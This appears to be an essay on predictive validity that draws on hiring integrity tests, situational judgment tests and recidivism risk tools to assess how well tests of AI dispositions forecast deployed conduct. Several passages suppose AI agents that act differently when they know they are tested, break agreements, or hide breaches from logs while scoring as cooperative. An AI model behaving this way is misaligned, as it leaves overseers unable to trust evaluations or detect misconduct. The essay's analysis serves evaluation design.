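# Predictive validity: what hiring tests and criminal risk tools imply for tests of AI dispositions

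## What it means for a test to predict conduct

Predictive validity, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which test scores forecast something that happens later. Employers, armies and courts want to know how people will behave before hiring, enlisting or releasing them, and researchers have been checking such forecasts against what people later did for about a century. They give a test, wait, measure the conduct that matters, and calculate how closely the scores correspond to it.

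AI developers now have a version of the same problem. They test a model before release for traits such as honesty or willingness to cooperate, and they want to infer from the result how the model will behave in use. These tests are disposition measures, which concern what a person or model tends to do rather than what it can do. The question is how accurate we should expect them to be, and what evidence their makers should have to produce, given what tests of people have achieved. The terms needed to state this question precisely come mostly from research on hiring.

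### Predictor and criterion

Suppose a company builds several hundred AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, to negotiate with suppliers. The agents differ in their underlying models and instructions. The company scores each agent on a cooperation test before deploying it, then counts how often it breaks an agreement over the next three months. The test score is the predictor, and the count is the criterion, meaning the later conduct as measured. The correlation between the two is the validity coefficient, which ranges from -1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and -1 or 1 means a perfect one. If the test works, high scorers will break fewer agreements and the coefficient will be negative. Researchers usually reverse such a criterion, here by counting agreements kept, so that a useful test has a positive coefficient.

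The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), which examined how the American armed services measure job performance, uses an invented example to show what a single coefficient summarizes. In the example, the test scores and later performance of 400 people correlate at .40.

| Test score | Unacceptable performance | Adequate | Above average | Superior | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
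| Low | 47 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 100 |
| Middle | 16 | 144 | 24 | 16 | 200 |
| High | 2 | 53 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| All | 65 | 237 | 65 | 33 | 400 |

The same figures could describe AI agents instead of people, with "unacceptable" meaning that an agent repeatedly breaks agreements. The base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is 65 in 400, or about 16%. The share is 47% among low scorers and 2% among high scorers, a large difference that a company would be foolish to ignore. Yet more than half of the low scorers are adequate or better, and 18 of the 65 unacceptable agents had middle or high scores.

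The base rate also limits what a company can learn from a study. If only one agent in a thousand broke agreements repeatedly, a sample of 400 would probably contain none, and the company would have nothing to correlate its scores with.

The National Research Council calls the choice of criterion the most fundamental problem in this kind of research. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the complete final goal of a selection programme the "ultimate criterion". Nobody ever measures it directly, and the criteria used in practice fall short of it in two ways. A criterion is deficient when it leaves out important parts of the conduct, and contaminated when irrelevant things affect it. The armed services had long validated their aptitude test against training grades, which were credible and easy to get. But those grades came mostly from written tests, so they could depend on verbal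 ability more than the job did and leave out the handling of equipment.

The company's count of broken agreements is deficient if it misses breaches that no supplier notices. It is contaminated if it counts late deliveries caused by network failures as breaches. Contamination is most harmful when the irrelevant factor is also related to the predictor. For example, if the company used the same AI model to grade the cooperation test and label the breaches, any quirk of that model would affect both the test scores and the breach count, making the test seem more predictive than it is.

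The timing of the two measurements also matters. In a predictive design, the company tests the agents first and measures the criterion later. In a concurrent design, it tests agents that are already at work and compares their scores with their conduct from about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker, and Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimate that they make up about 80% of the studies in published meta-analyses on hiring, which pool the results of many separate studies. The two designs can give different results, partly because job applicants have reasons to make their answers look good that current employees mostly lack. If agents keep a memory of past work, months of dealing with suppliers may also have changed how they respond to the test. A correlation could then reflect the work's effect on the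 scores rather than the test's ability to predict conduct.

Agents already at work may also be too much alike. If the company deployed only agents with high cooperation scores, their scores will vary little, and the correlation will be lower than it would have been among all the agents the company built. Psychologists call this range restriction, meaning that scores vary less in the validation sample than in the group on which the test will be used. Formulas exist for estimating the correlation in the wider group if the spread of scores there is known.

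Correlating test scores with later conduct produces criterion-related evidence of validity. The US government's Uniform Guidelines on employee selection (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) also describe two other kinds. (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review.) Content evidence consists of data showing that the test's material represents important aspects of the job. The company would have some if it drew its test items from real supplier negotiations. Construct evidence consists of data showing that the test measures an identifiable characteristic that matters for the job. The company would have to show that its scores reflect cooperativeness and not, for instance, just an agreeable tone. Either kind of evidence can be strong before anyone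 has examined a single later agreement. Petersen (2024), in *Validity*, stresses that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted for a given use, so the same scores can be more valid for one purpose than for another. A cooperation test that predicts how agents deal with suppliers may fail to predict how they treat each other.

### What a test-taker can do and what it usually does

Maximal performance is what a test-taker can do with its best effort, and typical performance is what it usually does. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2013) trace the distinction between tests of the two to the psychologist Lee Cronbach in 1960. A line of research that began in 1988 applied the distinction to job performance.

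In a large US Army research programme of the 1980s, soldiers carried out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each step on a checklist. Sackett and colleagues treat this as a measure of maximal performance, since most soldiers will do their best for a short time with someone watching. They expect ability to matter less for average performance over many months, because that also depends on how much effort people choose to make. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested part of this account on 138 people who did an internet-search task. Motivation, which they measured as the direction, level and persistence of effort, rose significantly in the maximum-performance condition. So a short, watched trial differs from ordinary work in more than length, because being watched changes people's motivation, which affects the result.

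The company wants to measure typical performance, which here means what an agent does when a cheaper offer arrives halfway through a contract and nobody is reading the log. Its test may not measure this. Suppose each item describes a negotiation, and the agent has to pick the reply that would honour the agreement. An agent that understands contracts well could get every item right and still break its own agreements. The test would be a useful measure of an ability that cooperation requires, but a poor measure of disposition.

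Research on situational judgment tests suggests that the wording of the question somewhat affects what the test measures. In these tests, people read a description of a situation and pick either the best response or the one they would choose. *Measuring Human Capabilities* (National Research Council, 2015) reports that when the instructions ask what one should do, scores correlate at .32 with cognitive ability and only .10 to .20 with personality. When they ask what one would do, scores correlate at .17 with cognitive ability and .30 to .33 with agreeableness, emotional stability and conscientiousness. The "should" wording is closer to a test of maximal performance, while the "would" wording is closer to a test of typical performance.

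The wording of the instructions should not be given too much weight, however, because validity patterns looked similar when researchers changed only the instructions and kept the content of the items the same. People still answer "would do" questions as part of a test, so they can fake their answers. Several studies cited by the National Research Council found these questions the easier kind to fake. A related worry about AI models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when tested, its developer does not get a sample of its typical conduct.

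### Error in the criterion

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it would put the same people in the same order. Criteria are often not very reliable. When the criterion is a supervisor's rating, much of the error comes from that supervisor's particular outlook, and another supervisor would have ranked the staff differently. Sackett and colleagues cite average agreement between raters of .61 for non-managerial jobs and .46 for managerial ones. Objective counts are more reliable but still contain error. Supermarket cashiers' speed, in items per minute, correlated at about .80 from one week to another, and researchers reached a reliability of .95 only by combining four weeks.

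An unreliable criterion lowers the correlation that a study can observe, however good the test. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let X be an agent's score on the cooperation test, and let Y be its measured record of keeping agreements. Treat Y as the sum of two parts: T, the agent's real tendency over the long run, and E, chance error that has nothing to do with T or with X. The error widens the spread of Y but adds nothing to what Y has in common with X. Reliability is the share of the variance of Y that comes from T, and it follows that

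correlation of X with Y = correlation of X with T × √(criterion reliability).

To estimate how well the test predicts the real tendency, one divides instead of multiplying:

corrected r = r / √(criterion reliability).

If the company observes a correlation of .20, and the reliability of its three-month record is .60, the corrected correlation is .20 / √.60 = .26. Personnel psychologists use the term operational validity for a validity coefficient with this correction and, where the data justify it, one for range restriction. They don't correct for measurement error in the test itself, because users must act on the scores as they are.

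The correction is legitimate but easy to abuse. Assuming a lower reliability produces a higher corrected validity: with .46 in place of .60, the same observed .20 becomes .29. When two reliability estimates are plausible, the higher one is therefore the more cautious choice, and Sackett and colleagues advise erring towards underestimates of validity. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, gives the rule as "when in doubt, don't correct." The company could estimate reliability itself by checking how well the agents' records in one month agree with their records in the next.

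The formula corrects only for random error, which may be the lesser problem for AI agents. A log that misses every concealed breach, month after month, can still be perfectly reliable, but the formula can't correct for the company having measured the wrong thing.

### What a correlation of .30 means

Suppose the company's test has a validity coefficient of .30. Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that the common practice of squaring the coefficient gives a misleading picture of the effect's size, although the test does explain only 9% of the variance in conduct. They use a borrowed example in which someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps the value of each coin that lands heads. The total payoff correlates at .45 with the nickel's toss and .89 with the dime's. Squaring these gives 20% and 80%, which suggests that the dime matters four times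 as much. It is worth only twice as much, which is the ratio of the unsquared correlations.

A more useful way to interpret a correlation is to split the agents into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, and suppose that half of all agents have good records. With a correlation of zero, 50 of every 100 high scorers would have good records. With a correlation of .30, the usual calculation gives 65, against 35 of every 100 low scorers. That somewhat overstates the test's accuracy when scores and conduct vary by degrees, as they do here. Funder and Ozer also give a closer approximation, of about 60 and 40. A firm choosing among hundreds of agents would still want that advantage.

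By the standards of psychology, .30 is a respectable result. Funder and Ozer call it large, and note that one review of 708 pooled correlations found an average of .19. They suspect that any correlation of .40 or more is a gross overestimate. In 1991 the National Research Council thought an observed validity of about .40 would not be unusual, but more recent evidence on hiring supports Funder and Ozer's doubts. Structured interviews have the highest average validity of the predictors of overall job performance that Sackett and colleagues compare, at .42 after correction. Small samples make estimates less certain, so even with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .10 just includes zero.

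A trait that only weakly predicts single events can still have a strong effect over many. A professional baseball player's batting skill has a correlation of only about .06 with the result of one turn at bat, but a player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many turns the difference between a good and a mediocre hitter is worth millions of dollars. Similarly, if an agent makes thousands of agreements and its tendency to break them is stable, a test may help the company estimate how many it will break in a year, even if the test barely predicts whether it will break the next one.

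The company cannot certify an individual agent on the basis of a correlation of .30. On the closer approximation, about 40 of every 100 agents in the better-scoring half would still have records in the worse half. The correlation also doesn't measure how often agents break agreements, and it would be exactly the same if every agent had broken ten more. To decide whether to trust one agent with one contract, the company needs a probability that the agent will break it, and needs to know whether such probabilities match observed frequencies, a property called calibration. Calibration is separate from how well the scores rank agents. Researchers often express ranking accuracy as the AUC, the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it.

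## Integrity tests and situational judgment tests in hiring

Employers have long bought questionnaires called integrity tests to judge whether job applicants will be honest and dependable at work. The company in the example wants to find much the same trait in its agents. In well over a hundred studies, psychologists have compared people's scores on these tests with their conduct. Two teams that pooled such studies disagreed widely about how well the tests predict misconduct, but both found that the answer depends heavily on who reports it.

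### What integrity tests ask

Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* traces early integrity tests to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s. Their makers mainly wanted to predict theft, but later broadened the aim to counterproductive work behavior, meaning conduct that harms the employer or colleagues, such as theft, absence or sabotage.

Overt integrity tests ask about dishonesty directly. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, collected examples in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), such as "How easy is it to get away with stealing?" Others ask whether taking pens home from work is stealing, or what share of the people the applicant knows would never steal. Some tests also ask applicants to admit past wrongdoing. An item that appears in SHRM's *Your Cheating Heart* asks for the most the applicant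 has ever stolen, with answers from nothing to more than $500.

The purpose of personality-based integrity tests is disguised. Their items include "How often do you blush?", a question about how often the applicant makes the bed, and the true-or-false statement "I like to take chances." The scores are meant to reflect traits such as hostility, thrill-seeking and trouble with authority. According to SHRM, the first test of this kind began when recruiters for the department store Bloomingdale's asked the psychologist Harrison Gough to help them spot applicants who would cheat, lie or steal. He gave them some questions from a general personality inventory he was developing.

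Sackett describes a third, less common type, which looks like a reasoning test. In one item, test-takers read that American cars have become more reliable and choose an explanation. One possible answer is that carmakers knew less about reliability 15 years ago. Another is that they used to build bad cars on purpose, to sell more spare parts. People who prefer the second answer may tend to see hostile motives in others, which can help them justify their own misconduct.

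Applicants have a reason to fake their answers, and scores on overt and personality-based tests improve substantially when researchers tell people to fake. The reasoning tests are harder to fake, but only if test-takers don't know what the tests measure. Sackett notes that real applicants' scores still predict conduct, so faking does not remove all of the tests' validity. In *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, the US Office of Personnel Management nonetheless advises caution with overt tests, because the correct answer can be easy to guess.

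### What researchers compare the scores with

To validate an integrity test, researchers need to know who misbehaved, but people who steal try to hide it. Researchers have relied on four main sources: thefts the employer detected or dismissals for theft; personnel records of absence, lateness and disciplinary action; supervisors' ratings of disruptive behavior or overall job performance; and test-takers' own reports of what they have done.

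Detected theft gives a validity study particularly few cases to work with. In the studies that OTA reviewed, employers caught between 2% and 10% of their hires stealing. In a separate survey of more than 9,000 employees, 28% in manufacturing, 33% in hospitals and 35% in retail admitted some kind of theft. Part of this gap arises because the survey defined theft broadly. In retail, 29% admitted misusing their staff discount, but fewer than 7% admitted taking merchandise. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat a clean record as proof of honesty.

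This uncertainty makes the results hard to interpret. OTA looked at studies in which employers hired applicants regardless of their test scores and then tracked who was caught stealing. Between 73% and 97% of those who had failed the test were never found stealing. Critics could argue that the test had wrongly labelled these people dishonest, but test publishers have answered that an unknown number of them were thieves who escaped detection.

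Admissions avoid the problem of detection, but the predictor and the criterion can then both depend on how willing someone is to admit to wrongdoing on a questionnaire. This can happen whether answers about past theft count towards the score, as in some overt tests, or researchers keep those questions out of the score and use them as the criterion, as they do for other tests.

### Two sets of estimates

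*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 validity coefficients covering 576,460 data points. Many of the results came from test publishers. Its best-known finding is that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with an operational validity of .41.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), a longer report by the same team, gives the figures behind this estimate. The estimate comes from only 23 of the coefficients, covering 6,674 people, all from predictive studies of job applicants. The average observed correlation in those studies was .25. The team took the reliability of supervisors' ratings to be .52, and dividing .25 by √.52 gives .35.

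The rest of the increase comes from a correction for range restriction. In the studies that reported the necessary data, the standard deviation of scores, a measure of their spread, was on average .81 times as large in the study sample as among applicants. Let r be the correlation in the narrower group, and let U be the wider spread divided by the narrower one. The usual formula is

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

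If r is .35 and U is 1/.81, or 1.23, the result is .41 or .42, depending on rounding. About two thirds of the increase from .25 to .41 therefore comes from the assumed unreliability of the ratings, and the rest comes from the assumed difference in spread.

The estimates for counterproductive behavior vary far more. The overall average was .47, but the corrected validities had a standard deviation of .37, so the average is a poor guide to how well a particular test will predict in a given workplace. Validity was .58 when the criterion was the test-taker's own admissions and .32 when it came from an outside source, such as company records or a supervisor. It was .56 in concurrent studies and .36 in predictive ones. These two contrasts overlap because the studies that used admissions were mostly concurrent. Ones and colleagues therefore divided the studies by all these features at once. Their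 corrected estimates for overt tests were as follows.

| Criterion | Design | Applicants | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, from outside sources | Predictive | .13 | .16 |
| Misconduct in general, from outside sources | Predictive | .39 | .09 |
| Misconduct in general, from outside sources | Concurrent | .32 | .94 |
| Theft, from admissions | Concurrent | .42 | .54 |
| Misconduct in general, from admissions | Concurrent | .46 | .99 |

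For an employer choosing among applicants, the relevant estimates of validity come from predictive studies of applicants, and they are .39 for general misconduct but only .13 for theft. For personality-based tests, the corresponding estimate for general misconduct is .29, from 62 studies of 76,835 applicants. The team found no predictive studies of applicants that compared scores on personality-based tests with theft alone.

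The correlations of .94 and .99 are hard to believe, because they would mean that a questionnaire ranked employees by their misconduct almost perfectly. Even supermarket cashiers' speeds in one week don't correlate that highly with their speeds the next. In the predictive studies, overt tests correlated at .39 with misconduct in general among applicants but at .09 among employees, and Ones and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. The .39 is the most relevant estimate in the table, but these anomalies make it somewhat suspect.

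*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies with 134 independent samples. It included only studies that met professional standards for test validation and concerned individuals' work behavior. The average observed correlation with job performance was .12, or .15 after correction for unreliability in the criterion. For counterproductive behavior, the figures were .26 and .32. The tests barely predicted whether people would leave their jobs, with a corrected validity of .09.

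Most of the new estimates were well below the old ones.

| Criterion | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | .34 | .15 |
| Counterproductive behavior, all studies | .47 | .32 |
| Counterproductive behavior, from self-reports | .58 | .42 |
| Counterproductive behavior, from outside sources | .32 | .11 (other people's reports), .15 (records) |

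The older figures include a correction for range restriction that the newer ones lack. This explains little of the gap between the validity estimates for job performance, since an illustrative correction raised the newer estimate only from .15 to .18. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found higher validities for job performance in studies by test publishers than in studies by others.

The overall figure of .32 for counterproductive behavior is much closer to .42 than to .11 or .15, so self-reports probably supplied most of the data behind it. If the researchers had collected more personnel records and fewer self-reports, they would have reported a lower average for the same tests.

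### Why the source of the criterion matters so much

One explanation for the gap is that self-reports make the tests look more valid than they are, because some people are more willing than others to admit misconduct. A candid person who once took money from a till may admit it on the integrity test, which lowers their score, and again when researchers ask about misconduct. A less candid person with the same history denies it both times. The test and the self-report then agree partly because both measure candour.

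An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose test scores correlate at .20 with people's real conduct, and self-reports correlate at .70 with it. If the scores and the self-reports had nothing else in common, they would correlate at .20 × .70 = .14. Now suppose candour is unrelated to conduct but correlates at .50 with both measures. This adds .50 × .50 = .25, for a total of .39. A disciplinary record that was as accurate as the self-reports but did not depend on candour would still correlate with the test at only .14. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found similar correlations of .42 and .15.

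The other explanation is that records make the tests look worse than they are. Suppose that 30% of employees steal and that the employer catches one thief in five, at random. Only 6% of employees will then have a record of theft. The correlation between stealing and having such a record is

√(.06 × .70 / (.30 × .94)) = .39.

A test that correlates at .30 with real theft will therefore correlate at only .30 × .39 = .12 with recorded theft. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a similar correlation, but in this example the test predicts real theft considerably better than .12 suggests.

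The standard correction for unreliability could fix this second problem only if researchers knew how unreliable the records were. Ones and colleagues found no reliability estimates for detected theft, so they used .69, the average for counterproductive behavior in general. They calculated that even a reliability of .30 would raise their estimate for theft only from .13 to .20. In the invented example, however, the theft records have a reliability of .39 squared, or .15, which would raise the estimate to .28.

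Both explanations are probably partly right. Ones and colleagues cite research on juvenile delinquency in which admissions correlate at about .50 with actual behavior, so self-reports do contain information about conduct. But a correlation of that size leaves plenty of room for candour and other influences to affect what people admit. I expect the true validity of a typical integrity test for misconduct to lie somewhere between the estimates from records and those from self-reports, but we can't tell where from either source alone.

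The company with the negotiating agents would face the same choice of sources. It could ask each agent whether it had kept its agreements, collect complaints from suppliers, or search its own logs. Asking the agents would be cheapest, but an agent that tends to describe itself as cooperative regardless of how it behaves would do well on both the test and the self-report. Complaints and logs avoid this problem, but they miss breaches that nobody notices.

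Concealment could also raise the correlation between test scores and records. An agent that hides its breaches from the logs and gives cooperative answers on the test will have a high score and a clean record. It therefore makes the test look more valid, although it is the kind of agent the company most needs to find. To guard against this, the company could pick some contracts at random and investigate them thoroughly, including contracts that raised no complaints. It could then estimate how many breaches its ordinary records miss and assess whether high-scoring agents are responsible for them.

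### The dispute over the two analyses

The *Journal of Applied Psychology* published the 2012 analysis with four responses. In one of them, *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) welcomed the finding that the tests are related to counterproductive behavior and attributed the analysis's more cautious conclusions to its limited scope.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, were much more critical of the new analysis. They objected that it covered only part of the available data and included some scales that were not integrity tests. They also disagreed with its handling of range restriction, and argued that a difference between publishers' studies and other studies does not prove bias. They considered it a serious weakness that the analysis did not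 divide the studies by all their important features at once.

If most self-report studies are also concurrent, some of the difference between .42 and .15 may come from the concurrent design rather than the self-reports. The earlier table gives this some support. In concurrent studies of overt tests among employees, validity was almost the same for admissions (.99) and outside sources (.94). But both numbers are implausible, so they are weak evidence. Among applicants in concurrent studies, the figures were .46 and .32, and the .32 comes from just two studies with 213 people.

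Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied to critics of their new analysis in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). They had asked how well the tests predict the work behavior of individuals, and had chosen studies that could answer that question. Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their criteria. Some kinds of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results. Studies involving polygraphs, for example, produced corrected validities of up to .80, but a polygraph examiner's verdict is a poor substitute for a record of what someone did at work. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also recalculated their results with some of the choices their critics preferred, and found little or no change.

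Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tested whether the two teams disagreed because they had pooled different kinds of study. They compared the two analyses on the studies that matter most to employers, which are predictive studies of applicants with criteria other than self-reports, and the results still differed. They concluded that the disagreement was also unlikely to come from the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections, or the chance variation that arises when a meta-analysis includes few studies. They could not find the cause because neither team had published a full list of the correlations it had used.

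The dispute therefore remains unresolved. For misconduct reported by someone other than the test-taker, the defensible estimates of validity run from .11 to .39, and a test at the upper end would be far more useful than one at the lower end. Sackett, in his own summary of the field, puts the average correlation between .2 and .3. If both teams had listed every coefficient with its sample, design and criterion, readers could have traced the disagreement to particular studies and narrowed the range. Developers who validate tests of AI models could easily publish such a list from the start.

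### Situational judgment tests

Integrity tests mostly ask about attitudes, habits and past acts. Many tests of AI models instead describe a scenario and record what the model chooses to do, so situational judgment tests are a closer parallel. *Situational Judgment Tests* (Lievens and Motowidlo, 2015) dates the first of these tests to the 1920s. Their modern popularity began in 1990, when researchers proposed them as a cheap alternative to exercises in which candidates act out parts of a job.

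An item might read as follows.

*You notice that a colleague, who is also a friend, has claimed pay for two hours that she did not work.*

- A. Report her to your supervisor.
- B. Ask her to correct the claim, and report her if she refuses.
- C. Say nothing.
- D. Ask other colleagues whether she has done it before.

Applicants may be told to pick the best response (knowledge instructions) or the one they would be most likely to choose (behavioral instructions). Suppose B earns full credit, and an applicant knows B is best but would in fact say nothing, which is option C. Under knowledge instructions, the applicant can honestly answer B and get full credit. Under behavioral instructions, the honest answer is C, which loses credit, so an applicant who wants the job has a reason to answer B anyway.

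In a 2007 meta-analysis, Michael McDaniel and colleagues pooled 118 correlations between situational judgment test scores and job performance, covering 24,756 people. The average correlation was .20, or .26 after correction. Test scores also correlated with cognitive ability, at .35 for "should" questions (knowledge instructions) and .19 for "would" questions (behavioral instructions) after correction. The figures of .32 and .17 given earlier are the same estimates before correction.

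Lievens and Motowidlo point out that most of this research was concurrent, so the people taking the tests had less reason to fake than applicants do. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* (2009) provides a better comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 2,184 medical college candidates to one of the two sets of instructions and kept the test content the same. Average scores did not differ meaningfully between the two groups, although earlier low-stakes studies had found differences. The two versions also predicted the later criterion equally well.

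The simplest explanation is that candidates who badly want a place answer both questions similarly, by choosing what they think the examiners will reward. This explanation can't be complete, because scores under knowledge instructions were still more closely related to cognitive ability. But it suggests that asking "what would you do?" is not enough to turn a test of knowledge into a test of disposition when the result matters to the test-taker.

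Situational judgment tests can predict performance even if people mostly report what they believe to be the best answer. Lievens and Motowidlo argue that this is because the tests measure general knowledge about which kinds of behavior work well, such as knowing that being considerate usually helps. People acquire much of this knowledge from their upbringing and schooling, but their personality also affects what they believe. In several studies, agreeable people gave higher ratings to agreeable responses, and people who rated helpful responses highly behaved more helpfully in role-plays. A person's opinion about the best response can therefore contain some information about how that person tends to behave.

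An experiment by Stefan Krumm and colleagues, which Lievens and Motowidlo describe, supports part of this account. The researchers gave some participants a teamwork test with the description of the situation removed from every item, leaving only the possible responses. For 71% of the items, this made no difference to how many people found the correct answer. Total scores differed by only about 3 points out of 30. So for most items, people could recognize the recommended behavior without knowing the situation.

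The company should worry about this result if it builds its cooperation test from written scenarios. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about how considerate people behave, and it may pick out the cooperative reply as easily as the participants did. The company could repeat the experiment by giving its agents only the replies, without the scenarios. If their scores barely changed, the test would be measuring whether they recognize cooperative behavior. In people, that ability is at least somewhat related to behaving cooperatively, but the company would have to find out whether the same is true of its agents. If nearly all the agents got nearly every item right, the scores would also vary too little to predict anything.

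### Revised estimates for job performance

Sackett and colleagues have revised the validity estimates for both kinds of test, partly because earlier researchers had often overcorrected for range restriction. They estimate that integrity tests correlate with overall job performance at .31, down from .41. For situational judgment tests, the estimate is .26 under either type of instruction.

The validity of integrity tests also varies more across settings, with a standard deviation of .20, compared with .10 for situational judgment tests with knowledge instructions and .12 for those with behavioral instructions. Employers should expect an integrity test's validity to be below .05 in about one setting in ten, which would make it almost useless for predicting performance there. The corresponding figures for situational judgment tests are .13 with knowledge instructions and .11 with behavioral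 instructions.

These figures show how well the tests predict overall job performance, not misconduct. An employee who works quickly, pleases customers and steals without getting caught can still get a high performance rating. The best available figures on how well integrity tests predict misconduct are still the disputed ones from the two earlier analyses.

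## Recidivism and violence risk instruments: ranking people and stating correct probabilities

Researchers have developed more than 400 instruments for assessing the risk of violence and other offending. Studies of these instruments show that a tool can rank people fairly well by risk and still give badly wrong probabilities. This is a problem for a court or parole board, which is usually deciding about one person and needs to know how likely that person is to offend again, whereas an employer with ten applicants for one job mostly needs to know which is best.

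### How the instruments work

An actuarial scale adds up points for facts about a person and converts the total into a probability of reoffending, using the reoffending rates of earlier groups (the norms). One of the most common is the Static-99R, for men convicted of sexual offences. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* (Baudin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021) describes its ten items. A man gets one point if he is under 35 on release and loses three if he is 60 or older. He gets up to three points for earlier sexual offences, and one each for facts such as having had a victim who was a stranger. Totals run from -3 to 12, and an evaluator can calculate the total from the case file without an interview.

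In structured professional judgment, an evaluator also rates a fixed list of risk factors, but then judges the overall risk instead of adding up points. The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment, or SARA, has 20 items, including recent employment problems and past violations of "no contact" orders. The evaluator marks each item absent, partially or possibly present, or present, and then rates the person's risk as low, moderate or high. A single item can justify a high rating if the evaluator thinks it indicates imminent harm.

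The evaluator's judgment seems to make little difference to accuracy. Allard, Higgs and Slight (2024), in *Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment*, found an average AUC of .65 for evaluators' overall ratings and .63 for sums of the items in predicting further violence against a partner. Evaluators agreed less with each other on the overall ratings than on the sums. But the evidence on the overall ratings is thin, because most studies of the tool only summed the items.

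Researchers generally validate both kinds of instrument by scoring people at sentencing or release, following them for a fixed period, and counting new arrests or convictions. Many studies save time by scoring old case files after the follow-up period has ended, and the scorers in these studies should not know who reoffended.

Like employers' records of theft, this criterion misses undetected offences. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals, only three of which used reports from the patients or people who knew them. Ogonah and colleagues also point out that a tool's warnings can prevent the outcome it predicts. If a clinic closely supervises a patient because of a high score, and this stops an assault, the study will count a correct warning as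 a false alarm. The company with the negotiating agents would have the same problem if it restricted the agents that did badly on its cooperation test.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 prisoners into three groups on release, and researchers record who reoffends within two years.

| Group | People | Reoffended | Observed rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 20 | 4% | 8% |
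| Middle | 300 | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| High | 200 | 50 | 25% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 20% |

Pairing each of the 100 reoffenders with each of the 900 people who did not reoffend gives 90,000 pairs. The reoffender is in the higher group in 51,900 pairs, and both people are in the same group in 25,200. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (51,900 + 12,600) / 90,000 ≈ .72.

An AUC of .72 is good by the standards of this field, but every prediction is twice as high as it should be. In the middle group, the tool predicts that 20% will reoffend, and 10% do. If its makers halved all the predictions, every probability would be correct, but the AUC would still be .72 because the order of the groups would be the same. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank people (discrimination), so researchers need other measures to check the probabilities.

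The expected/observed ratio, or E/O, is the number of reoffenders the tool predicts divided by the number of people who reoffend. Here the tool predicts 40 + 60 + 100 = 200 and the observed number is 100, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the total is right, and a higher ratio means the tool overpredicts. The total can be right even when the individual predictions don't distinguish reoffenders from everyone else. If the tool gave everyone a 10% risk, its E/O would be 1, but its AUC would be .5, which is chance.

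A calibration curve plots the observed rate against the predicted rate for each group. If a tool is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. In the example, all three points fall below it. Researchers often summarize the curve with a calibration slope, which should be close to 1. A slope below 1 usually means the predictions are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low.

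The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between each person's predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for reoffending and 0 for not reoffending, so lower is better. The tool in the example has an AUC of .72, but its Brier score of .100 is worse than the .090 that would result from giving the same 10% forecast for everyone. Halving the tool's predictions would improve its score to .084.

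Undetected offences affect calibration much more than ranking. Suppose the makers have corrected the predictions to 4%, 10% and 25%, but the police catch only half of the reoffenders, at random. The AUC calculated from police records would drop only from .72 to .71, while the E/O would rise from 1 to 2. A tool that seems to overpredict may therefore be giving accurate probabilities of real offending. But if the police watch high scorers more closely, the records could distort the ranking too.

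Miscalibration is fairly easy to fix once researchers have outcome data. OxRec, a tool from Oxford University built from data on Swedish prisoners, uses facts such as age, sex and drug use to estimate the risk of reoffending within two years. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested it on 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation in the Netherlands. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV), reports that OxRec overpredicted reoffending in the Dutch data, so its developers lowered everyone's estimates in the same way. This adjustment can correct the average probability but can't improve the ranking. The AUC, which measures ranking, was .68 in the Dutch study and .75 in the original Swedish one.

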